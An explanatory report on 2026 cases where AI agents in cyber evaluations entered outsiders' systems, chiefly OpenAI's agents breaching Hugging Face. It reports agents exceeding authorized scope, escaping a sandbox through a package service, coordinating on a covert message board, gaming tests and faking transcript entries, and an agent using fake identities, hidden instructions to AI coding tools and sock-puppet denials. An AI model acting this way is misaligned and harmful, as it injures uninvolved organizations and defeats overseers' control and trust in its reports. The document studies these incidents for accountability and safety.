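# When an AI agent's unauthorized action counts as an attack

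## Agents, security tests and the disputed word "attack"

During 2026, AI agents taking security tests broke into computer systems whose owners had not agreed to take part. In the best-known case, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an intruder had entered its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an unknown "attacker" working through an autonomous AI agent system, and the company reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Five days later OpenAI (2026), the developer of ChatGPT, announced that the intruder was a combination of its own models. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills, and the models had gone into Hugging Face's systems to get the test answers.

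People disagreed about what to call the event even after the intruder was identified. Four days after OpenAI's announcement, Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wrote of "the first autonomous agent cyber attack", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. But SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a commentary for security professionals, said, "There was no external adversary." The neutral word is *intrusion*, which means entry into a computer system without its owner's permission, whatever the cause or motive. Many speakers think an *attack* requires something more, but differ over whether that is malice, intent or harm. Others call any unauthorized entry an attack.

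### Agents and the tests they take

An AI agent is an AI model that is given tools and a goal and takes many steps without a person approving each one. The tools are programs, such as a web browser or a command line, that the model can start by writing a command. For one set of tests in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), a report from government AI institutes in several countries, Seah, Zheng and colleagues built a simple agent. They gave a model a choice of tools, told it to plan before using one and to reflect on earlier uses, and let it either call another tool or return a final answer. They adapted some of the tasks from older chatbot tests by turning "how can I do this" questions into "do this for me" instructions.

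Such a run can last many hours. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that each test run in which its models entered outsiders' systems involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The tester also doesn't set the steps an agent takes. In another part of their exercise, Seah and colleagues removed an agent's tool for running Python code but left Python itself installed, and agents started it from the command line instead. The workaround did no harm, but it shows that a tester may learn little from a list of permitted tools about what an agent can reach.

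A cyber evaluation tests how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Many are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the testers hide a piece of secret text, the flag, on a target machine and the agent has to retrieve it. OpenAI was running an evaluation called ExploitGym when its models entered Hugging Face. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes 898 tasks built from real flaws in ordinary programs, a browser component and the Linux operating system. Each task starts with an input that triggers a known flaw, and the agent must develop it into a way to run code with privileges it should not have. A correct flag counts only if a second AI agent, after reading the record of the attempt, finds that the first used the intended flaw and not a shortcut. With two hours per task, the two strongest models tested solved 157 and 120 tasks.

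In a record of these exercises, the word "unauthorized" does not by itself mean that anyone has overridden a real person's wishes. Wang and colleagues place the flag outside the agent's "authorized scope" and define success as "unauthorized code execution", but the testers built the target so that an agent could break into it. The real owner has agreed to the break-in, and only the pretend owner in the test refuses it.

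Larger tests use cyber ranges, which AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes as simulated networks that experts build with a sequence of weaknesses to work through. Its earlier ranges lacked the active defenders and alarms of a well-protected company. Its newest range, covered in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), is more realistic. It simulates a company network that was reviewed for security, and its designers planted no way in. Both OpenAI models named in the title solved it. This realism makes the result more informative, but it presumably also gives an agent fewer clues for telling a test from a real network.

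### Sandboxes and missing safeguards

Testers normally run agents inside a sandbox, an environment meant to keep a program under test away from other systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers that carry out the actions a model produces. Few useful sandboxes are completely sealed. OpenAI's agents sometimes needed to install software, so the company let them use an internal service that fetched it from outside. The agents reached the internet through flaws in that service.

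Other testers draw the boundary elsewhere. AISI's *Incident Report* covers tests in July 2026 in which the sandbox protected the institute's own systems but deliberately left the internet open, so that agents could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. For their tests on fraud and leaked information, Seah and colleagues instead used tools that only simulated the actions an agent requested. They accepted some loss of realism to avoid unplanned effects on the world.

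Safeguards are the filters and monitors that normally block harmful use of a model. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests. Testers often remove or weaken these protections in cyber evaluations, because a model that refuses a task scores zero whether or not it could have done it. OpenAI says it needs to know a model's full capability to decide what protection the model requires before release. Filters can also block legitimate security work. When Hugging Face staff sent records of the intrusion to commercial models for analysis, the filters blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker.

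Testing models without filters is common. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, quotes Joshua Saxe, who formerly worked on AI cybersecurity at Meta, calling OpenAI's testing "totally normal". But the case for removing filters does not apply to monitors that watch a run and alert staff, since these need not lower the score. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but did not run them on these evaluations. It later concluded that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

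### Four questions about an intrusion

Authorization is permission to enter or use a system, given by someone entitled to give it. Its scope is the set of systems and methods it covers. OpenAI could authorize its agents to break into its own practice machines, but it could not authorize them to break into Hugging Face's systems.

Scope can be unclear even when the tester has the right to set it. In a post on tests by outside partners, OpenAI (2026) explains that AISI's instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not cover how they could use the open internet. AISI still judged their actions against outside services unsanctioned. Agents can also accept permission from the wrong source. During the Hugging Face intrusion, one agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorized harm to real infrastructure, and it paused. Another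 agent then posted "GO" on a message board the agents had improvised. The first agent took this as authorization and continued, although no person with the right to decide had said anything.

The agent's autonomy depends on which steps a person chose. People at OpenAI chose the goal, the tools and the network rules, and chose to leave out filters, but nobody there chose Hugging Face as a target. Two experts who spoke to Stokel-Walker don't obviously disagree about the facts, but they emphasize different ones. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, focuses on the goal the agent was given: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, puts more weight on how the agent pursued that goal, and said that hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to finish the task.

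Judging intent means asking what the agent and its operator were each trying to do and what each knew. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the models' actions "unintended" and a "byproduct" of their attempts to solve the evaluation. That describes the company's purpose, and it can be true whatever was going on in the models. Knowledge is separate from purpose, and the security researcher Marcus Hutchins stressed it when he discussed the law in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*: "it's that you knowingly hack a website".

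It is hard to tell what an AI agent knew when it acted. Anthropic first described its own models' intrusions as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept referring to the real internet as a simulation. It later withdrew that interpretation, saying it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about a model's beliefs from the model's statements alone. After further experiments, it found "recklessness", by which it meant a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could lead to harm. Lawyers use the same word for consciously taking an unjustified risk, which is harder to establish because it is a claim about a mental state.

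Harm covers what an intruder damaged, took or put at risk. In its first announcement, Hugging Face reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, the passwords and keys that its services use. It had found no tampering with public models, but it still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials, hire forensic specialists and advise its users to replace their own access tokens. In AISI's case, one agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but still treated the event as a serious incident, which a definition limited to completed damage would exclude.

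### When the answers disagree

Suppose a tester tells an agent to retrieve a file called "results" from a practice server, but the server is down. The agent finds a server with a similar name, which belongs to a small accounting firm that has never heard of the tester. The agent guesses the password, copies a file called "results" and reports success.

The agent's action was unauthorized, because the firm gave no permission. The agent was partly autonomous, since the tester chose the file and the agent chose the server. The tester meant the firm no harm, and the agent directed every step at the file. As for harm, the file was a list of clients, and nothing was missing, but the firm spent its weekend changing passwords and phoning people. The owner will probably call this an attack and the tester will probably call it an accident, and the facts partly support both.

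Either of two further details would make the event look worse, though neither would change what happened to the firm that weekend. If the agent had written "this address belongs to a real company" in its log before it guessed the password, the line would suggest that the agent knew its target was real. If the tester had watched an agent do the same thing a month earlier and changed nothing, that would show that the tester had ignored a known risk.

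OpenAI's post on outside testing describes an exercise by Irregular, a security testing company, in which a fictional target's name matched a real web address. Irregular had meant to keep the exercise offline, but a configuration mistake left the internet accessible. The model exploited the real website, apparently taking it for part of the exercise. In a similar case at Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized in its reasoning that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was in scope because it shared the fictional target's name and was reachable from the exercise. Assuming that a real company has consented to an attack is a different error from mistaking a real server for a fake one, though the website's owner may see no difference. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Claude run with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead significantly less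 often.

### What "only a test" can mean

When people say an intrusion was only a test, they may mean that the behaviour was an artifact of the test's setup and would not occur elsewhere, or they may mean that nobody is to blame.

There is evidence for the first claim. After the intrusion, OpenAI built an evaluation of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the public ChatGPT product's instructions and surrounding software. AISI reports no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to conduct a cyberattack.

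But the hundredfold drop was measured with the model's protections in place, so it is weaker evidence of what the same model would do for someone who ran it without them. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings. Faulty instructions made some tasks look impossible by the intended route, but AISI found that they do not fully explain what happened, because some agents went out of bounds even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, which is a reason to be cautious about predicting where it will occur next.

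The second claim needs separate support, and the first may undermine it. If the set-up explains the behaviour, the people who chose the set-up have more to answer for. Woodward, who denies that the agent ran amok, also called it "probably slightly reckless" to let it get so far. AISI acknowledges that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities grew. OpenAI writes that its incident "should never have occurred". One could still argue that a tester who followed common practice deserves little blame for a result that few expected. That argument would depend on what testers could have foreseen, not merely on the fact that they were running a test.

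Even if both claims were true, they would concern only the model and the tester, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part. On 20 July, a day before the public announcement, OpenAI told Hugging Face whose models had been in its systems. By then Hugging Face had already rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. Being told afterwards did not mean it had permitted the entry.

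## The OpenAI intrusion into Hugging Face

On 11 July 2026 OpenAI's agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's production machines, the computers behind its live service, and they kept access until 13 July. Hugging Face described the intrusion in a notice on 16 July and in a technical timeline on 27 July. OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July and published a technical report on 26 August. The two companies' accounts largely agree on what the agents did. It is harder to establish what people at OpenAI knew beforehand, and the relevant events begin in May.

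### Warning signs from May to July

The agents left OpenAI's sandbox through the internal service that fetched software packages for them, which they had been misusing for two months. OpenAI reports that on 8 May an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried and failed to make the package service fetch the files, and happened to leave a file of its own there. Four days later, an agent that lacked a different file left a note on the service asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and added more, until they were using the service as a message board. They could post there without hacking because OpenAI had given them a shared password for the service.

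On 13 May another agent searched Hugging Face's website for the same missing file, using a user's access token that it had found exposed online. OpenAI disclosed this in August. In September an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, reported more activity from the same day. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI’s Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), he found evidence that agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and sent unusually formatted files to the company's servers. Researchers who reviewed his evidence thought the agents were mapping or testing the network. They saw no sign of a breach, and neither they nor OpenAI found a link to the July intrusion. OpenAI apparently missed the probing at the time, so it is poor evidence of what the company knew in May, but it does show that agents were already using strangers' accounts when they got stuck on a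 task.

By 26 May, agents had found a flaw that let them send internet requests through the package service. Around that time, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and getting internet access that the rules did not allow, so somebody at the company knew from then on that agents could get around its network limits. OpenAI has not named the team or explained what it did with the observation.

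The next sign came from the evaluation that later led to the Hugging Face intrusion. On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gave themselves administrator rights over the package service. The following day, a security tool alerted staff to scanning of the internal research network. Responders traced the scanning to the ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other systems. On-call staff then advised that "stopping the evaluation run was not required".

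OpenAI's report doesn't explain that advice. Scanning may have looked normal in a test of hacking skill, but the responders had already connected it with the package service, which was OpenAI's own equipment and not a practice target. So some staff knew on 27 June that agents were operating outside the exercise, although the report doesn't indicate that they knew about the administrator rights.

They learned of those a week later. Heavy agent traffic knocked out the package service late on 4 July, and on 5 July the people repairing it found an unauthorized user account and scripts that let the agents run commands. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaws they knew about and informed JFrog, which makes the software. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, knowing that its agents had taken over a piece of its infrastructure. It had responded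 by repairing the infrastructure, which would have been enough only if the agents could not find another flaw.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board, or did not see what it meant, when they dealt with the events of 5 July. Yet responders had identified the board on 27 June, and another team had seen an agent using it in May. Between them, people at the company had most of the relevant facts, but they had not put them together. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the accompanying blog post, published the same day, that they "should have".

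### From the test to Hugging Face

The agents regained access to the public internet a few minutes after midnight on 8 July (all times are UTC), less than two days after OpenAI started using the repaired package service. That evening they rebuilt their message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, two organizations that study risks from AI. OpenAI had meant to keep every agent isolated from the others, but the investigators counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files.

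Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could solve as intended. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up and instead looked for help elsewhere. Several guessed that Hugging Face might store material about the test.

On 9 July an agent broke into an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the public. The agents then used the application to reach other systems. On 10 July one of them found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials exposed in a public dataset and shared them on the board. Early the next morning an agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal internal information, including credentials for the production system. By that afternoon agents were running commands on the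 servers. In under 13 hours they went from one machine to administrator-level control in several clusters, the groups of linked machines that run Hugging Face's services.

Over the next day and a half, the agents collected passwords and keys for Hugging Face's databases, cloud accounts, private network and staff messaging. In the early hours of 12 July, many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, and activity fell from then on. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended those runs, since the agents had shown no sign of expecting to run out of budget. On 13 July, agents changed a private code repository and opened a proposal to merge the change, but the proposal was closed and the change did not reach the product. Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out that day.

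### How large it was and what it left alone

Hugging Face's first notice mentioned more than 17,000 recorded events. Its later timeline, quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, raised this to about 17,600 "attacker actions that we were able to recover". That figure covers 9 to 13 July, so it includes actions from before the agents got inside Hugging Face. The company took it from logs on a single code sandbox that the agents had been using, and nobody has published a complete count.

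According to OpenAI's report, the agents ran code on 41 production machines, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part, according to Wijk and colleagues. In an update to its first announcement, OpenAI added that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter one account at each of four other online services. They used one account to relay traffic and store material, used another for data storage, and only read what was in the remaining two. OpenAI found no broader effect on those services.

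Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, and it checked the software packages it publishes and found them clean. Its later timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), lists five datasets as the only customer content that the agents accessed. The datasets' names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym or CyberGym, a related test. The agents also read some technical records of customers' search queries. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

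This narrow selection supports the view that the agents wanted material about the test and were not interested in Hugging Face's customers as such. But "accessed" understates what the agents did with some of the data. One agent copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. Others put an encrypted copy of a private test archive on a public page, where more agents could collect it. OpenAI does not say whether anyone else downloaded this material.

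Hugging Face also corrected parts of its timeline. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* records changes to the campaign's duration and the description of the datasets. On 30 July the company clarified that ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in OpenAI's test. An unknown third party had set up the outside application that the agents took over, and had labelled it CyberGym.

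### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses AI to sort through security records, detected the intrusion, but OpenAI's did not. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's public notice, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data.

The alert that OpenAI received on 19 July was about its own research network. Agents had turned back to it and gained administrator control of a cluster that day. While cleaning up, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July to have the credentials cancelled, and learned that the company, which was investigating the same intruder, had already replaced two of them after its own break-in.

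In its first announcement, OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The team did discover the agents' later activity on OpenAI's network, but it learned that OpenAI's agents were behind the break-in at Hugging Face only by comparing findings with Hugging Face, a week after the intrusion had ended. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI had not noticed its agents' hacking until after the FBI had been notified. The dates in OpenAI's report fit that account, because Hugging Face had already mentioned on 16 July that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

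### What each side called it

Hugging Face gave its first notice a neutral title, "Security incident disclosure". The notice opened with "intrusion" and "unauthorized access", and later used "campaign", "attack" and "adversary". Hugging Face did not yet know who was responsible. It supposed that the intruder was using either a commercial model with its protections broken or a freely downloadable model without any. Both guesses implied a person with hostile aims, so calling in law enforcement was an ordinary step. The press made the same assumption. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described one of the first documented cases of an AI agent "driving a cyberattack". The word "attack" was therefore in use before the public knew that there had been a test.

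The next day OpenAI called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident". Its announcement used "attack" for techniques and "attackers" for other people, but never applied either word to what its own models had done. In the headline, OpenAI and Hugging Face were partnering "to address security incident during model evaluation". Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, also wrote "incident" in a friendly statement on the same page. Four days later he posted publicly about an "attack" and asked OpenAI to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro. The facts had hardly changed by then, but he was now making a list of demands rather than contributing to a joint announcement.

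OpenAI also changed its emphasis. On 24 July a spokesperson told Fortune that the "unprecedented incident" marked "an important moment for AI safety" (*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). The statement no longer used the word "cyber", and it was more about how AI systems behave than about a breach of somebody's network.

Hugging Face kept using the same terms after learning that OpenAI's models had caused the incident. Its timeline of 27 July names the models as the cause, but still has "Intrusion" in its title and "attacker actions" in its text. Hugging Face apparently did not think an attacker had to be malicious. The programmer Simon Willison linked to the timeline in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) and called the incident an "accidental cyberattack".

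In the opening paragraph of its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI introduced a new term, writing that the models "performed computer network exploitation" of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. In American military usage, that phrase traditionally meant entering networks to gather information, while "computer network attack" meant disrupting or destroying them. In that sense the term fits this case, because the agents copied a great deal and broke little. But OpenAI does not define the term and may not have had the military distinction in mind. Elsewhere in the report it refers to "the Hugging Face attack" and concludes that agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments", so by then it was evidently not avoiding the word "attack". It was more consistent in calling the models' actions "unintended", which it did from the first page.

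Elsewhere in the report, OpenAI comes closer to classifying the event, calling it the first known case of a group of automated agents "acting offensively without authorization". In that description, OpenAI concedes that the agents lacked permission and acted offensively, but makes no claim about what anyone intended.

### The four criteria

Authorization is the easiest to judge. Hugging Face had not given it. The users whose credentials the agents found had been careless with them but had not consented to their use, and even their consent could not have authorized access to the company's production machines. OpenAI's instructions did not authorize the conduct either. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents were told to use only one specified flaw in their practice target.

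The agents did have permission for a few of their actions. Before the break-in, some agents applied for access to restricted datasets on Hugging Face, and the owners approved a few of the requests, presumably without knowing that AI agents were asking. The hijacked application on Modal did not require a password, so anyone could use it, but that did not give anyone permission to take it over. These details would matter if the agents had stopped there, but they did not authorize the entry into the production system.

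The agents showed autonomy by choosing the target and dividing up the work among themselves, with one sending hundreds of assignments to others. But people had shaped these agents. OpenAI trained the model behind most of the activity to be persistent and to work in groups. The training also sometimes rewarded cheating. In one exercise, an agent that had to recreate a hidden program instead broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it, and the training system scored this as a success. OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of agents at once, some with budgets that let them run for days.

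OpenAI stresses that the main model involved was an internal prototype it never meant to release. Wijk and colleagues estimate that this model powered about 95% of the agents. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public but ran here without its usual filters. Sol agents reproduced one of the break-ins and copied private data, so the prototype's peculiarities cannot fully explain the intrusion.

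The company's intent has to be judged separately from its agents' intent. There is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, and the company had an obvious interest in avoiding it, since agents that cheat make the test results unreliable. The agents' goal is less certain than the first reports suggested. In July OpenAI said the agents were after the test solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored. Many had already obtained correct answers illegitimately and wanted to hide this from a checker that OpenAI was not actually using. On either account, the agents meant to cheat on a test, not to harm Hugging Face. Some of their written reasoning indicates that they understood the systems belonged to someone else.

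The harder question about OpenAI is what it could have foreseen. By 7 July, people at the company knew that agents had reached the internet against the rules and had taken over an internal service. The published record does not show that anyone expected a break-in at another company. It also does not show who approved the restart or what that person had heard about the message board. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handled the early signs.

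The outside investigation could not fill this gap. OpenAI asked Wijk and colleagues to look at 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all of their data came from 7 July onwards. Their remit excluded the company's safeguards, its response and the events in May. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also noted the narrow period. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' text, though they took no payment and reported only limited redactions. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped to validate OpenAI's key findings, but it was assisting OpenAI's outside lawyers. OpenAI is therefore the main source on what it knew, and it has an interest in how that question is answered.

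The intrusion harmed Hugging Face, which lost control of private code and many credentials and had to pay for repairs. As a precaution, it recommended that users review recent activity on their accounts. Neither company estimates the cost of the harm in the reports discussed here. The agents could have done far more damage had their task called for it, since OpenAI acknowledges they had shown they could modify Hugging Face's computing infrastructure.

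The reassuring findings are limited by the records behind them. Investigators found no evidence of tampering, but that does not prove that none occurred. The agents were trying to falsify their own records to fool the automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues found faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. All were small, obvious trials, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones. They were also missing nearly a tenth of the agents' activity on the message board, and because there was too much material to read, they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. Hugging Face's checks of its own packages do not depend on those transcripts, so they are stronger evidence that the damage did not spread to its users' software.

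## Other tests in which agents reached real targets

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. The search began on 23 July, and by the next day Anthropic had found three organizations whose systems Claude models had entered. Within two weeks OpenAI, Meta and AISI had disclosed further tests in which agents acted against outsiders, and Google followed in September. The agents in these tests already had internet access, unlike those that reached Hugging Face, which had broken out of a sandbox.

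### Anthropic's four cases

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude broke into an outside organization. All six were capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, a security testing company. Anthropic's instructions told the model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet. The instructions set no limits on where the model could look for the flag.

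Four of the six runs hit the same company, whose name matched the fictional target's. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions attacking the practice target before it looked elsewhere and found the real company's website. In July Anthropic reported that the model had extracted credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic's longer assessment, published in September, added that the model had downloaded all the users' email addresses, copied chat histories and deleted a user's account. The July report was accurate, but leaving out these details made the harm sound smaller.

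Claude Mythos 5 wrote a malicious software package and published it on PyPI, the public Python registry, expecting the fictional target to install it. It spent most of the session opening the account it needed, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. The package was online for less than an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that routinely install new packages to check them for malware. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and Claude used them to enter that company's live database, although it had never chosen the company as a target.

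An unreleased research model lost its target when the test environment shut the target machine down after 24 hours, as configured. While searching for it, the model scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one company's application, where it installed a script for remote control. It stopped when it recognized a real company's name. In July Anthropic cited its stopping as one of the reasons for "cautious optimism". When Anthropic later replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off in only 5.5% of attempts, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

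The fourth case dates from January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target by giving it a network address already in use by another machine. The model recognized that the task had become impossible and tried to end it, but the command failed because of a mistake in Anthropic's software. It tried seven more times to end the task. It also broke into an outsider's machine, gained administrator rights and read one person's private information, and it continued until it used up its budget.

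A working way to quit the task might well have prevented this. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with the option to quit without penalty, the model took it every time within four turns of losing its target. The set-up therefore explains much of what happened, although neither model had to treat a stranger's machine as a substitute target.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic blamed both the models' behaviour and the operational failure it had first emphasized. The company used the word "attack" throughout this period. In July it wrote that Opus 4.7 had "continued its attack", while OpenAI was avoiding the word for its own models' actions. Anthropic evidently thought that its models' actions could be an attack even when they resulted from someone's configuration mistake.

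### One testing company, four developers

Irregular tests models for several developers, so a flaw in one of its exercises could affect them all. On 29 July, it told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had exploited the real website whose address matched a fictional target's name. According to OpenAI, the weakness was basic, and the model also found credentials and used them to operate the site. Irregular identified no effects beyond the site's own data.

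On 5 August, a Meta spokesperson told CNN that "a misconfiguration by Irregular" had given Meta's model Muse Spark internet access, and that the model had exploited a vulnerability at another company. Willison (2026), who had just created a tag for "accidental cyberattacks", includes the statement in a running log of such cases. Meta compared the breach to those at other developers and offered few details.

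Google's cases happened in May but were the last to become public. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Gemini entered three companies' systems during an Irregular exercise in which the fictional company again had a real company's name. The model guessed passwords until it got into one company's systems, and it entered the other two using credentials it had found in a public repository. Google said that the model stopped each time after determining that the company was real. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) added that it reportedly retrieved no information.

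According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the exercise tested whether a model could help a malicious employee access a company's production database. Irregular's engineers normally check that an invented company name is not in use, but this time they missed a little-known web address that used the same name. Irregular reports that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

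Irregular stresses that the models had the internal addresses of their practice target and no instruction to go anywhere else. Anthropic stresses that no instruction told them to stay there. Both can be right, because giving the models one target does not forbid them from going elsewhere. Anthropic now asks outside testers to state what is out of scope and to phrase limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). An agent given only the description breaks no rule if it finds that it does have access and goes online.

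It is less clear whether the open connection was a mistake. Irregular calls it unintentional, and Anthropic writes that neither company knew about it. But Anthropic also attributes it to a "misunderstanding" between the two, and a source told Sabin that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on procedures for tests that typically ran with internet access. If that is right, Irregular may have expected internet access while the developers were telling their models they had none. One unnamed source is thin evidence, but a failure to agree would make at least two parties responsible instead of one.

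Irregular also says that the disclosures made after 30 July concern the same underlying issue and are "not materially separate incidents". Some evidence supports this. Several developers' models targeted the same web address, and inside the company's system Opus 4.7 found users with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left. There may therefore be fewer victims than the separate announcements suggest. But Irregular traces the issue to "a single evaluation scenario", whereas Anthropic's cases came from different scenarios, and only the Opus 4.7 runs involved a matching name.

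ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* added to the confusion by saying that the agents "escaped" from Irregular's environment. Irregular rejected that description, and Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) quotes its denial that there had been a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". Irregular is right that there was no escape, because nothing was holding the agents in.

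It is less convincing when it argues that the name-matching case shows nothing notable about any particular model's behaviour. Breaking into the poorly defended website took no great skill, but according to Google, Gemini left when it identified where it was, whereas Opus 4.7 identified the system as real in all four runs and kept going.

### AISI's open connection

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. It ran its challenge 122 times with seven models, to compare a new cyber range with an older one. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions that AISI had not authorized. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs.

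These rates aren't directly comparable with Irregular's far lower 1 in 10,000. All of AISI's agents had a working connection, whereas many of the runs in the other totals may have had none. AISI also counted lesser acts, such as opening accounts with outside services, while Anthropic counted only break-ins.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 searched the code-sharing site GitHub and chose a project it apparently mistook for part of the exercise. According to AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, the agent researched the project's maintainers, emailed them under invented names and planted hidden instructions for AI coding tools to get its malicious code accepted. When a member of the public warned that the code was malware, the agent denied it. It then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong, and planned to wait a few minutes before posting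 so that the two comments would not look coordinated.

The deception was more elaborate than any Anthropic reported, but the agent barely got into anyone's system. It came closest when a suspicious outsider ran the code in an isolated environment as a precaution, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the agent failed only narrowly, and because people were alert.

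GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions were milder. It picked up an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view, used it to look for a way into the practice network, and registered accounts with outside providers. It also made a server containing attack code reachable from the internet. The code was meant for the practice network, and the setup did not work. OpenAI says AISI still considered this unsanctioned because it involved real services outside the test and the task did not require it.

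AISI's security staff discovered the behaviour on 28 July, when they noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They ended every run within an hour of the alert. The behaviour had begun on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement and two days after Anthropic halted its own cyber evaluations. AISI presumably did not know about Anthropic's decision, which became public later, but it could have read about Hugging Face by then. Its failure to reconsider open internet access sooner is therefore harder to excuse than it would have been in June.

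AISI calls all this "unsanctioned agent behaviour" in the title of its report. It describes the work on the GitHub project as an "attempted supply-chain attack", meaning an attempt to reach victims through software they trust. Like Anthropic, AISI uses "attack" for what the agent did and "incident" for the whole event.

### The cases compared

The table sets these cases beside the intrusion into Hugging Face.

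| Test | What the agent was told | Internet access intended? | Barrier broken? | Who was targeted | Known harm | Who discovered it | What the tester called it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, with Irregular (four cases) | It was in a simulation with no internet access | No | No | A company with the target's name, a security company and other outsiders | User data copied, an account deleted, credentials taken | Anthropic, by searching old records | First an operational failure, later also misaligned behaviour |
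| OpenAI, with Irregular | It had no internet access | No | No | A website with the target's name | None found beyond the site's own data | Irregular | An incident beyond "intended testing boundaries" |
| Meta, with Irregular | Not specified | No | No | Another company | Not specified | Apparently Irregular | The result of a "misconfiguration" |
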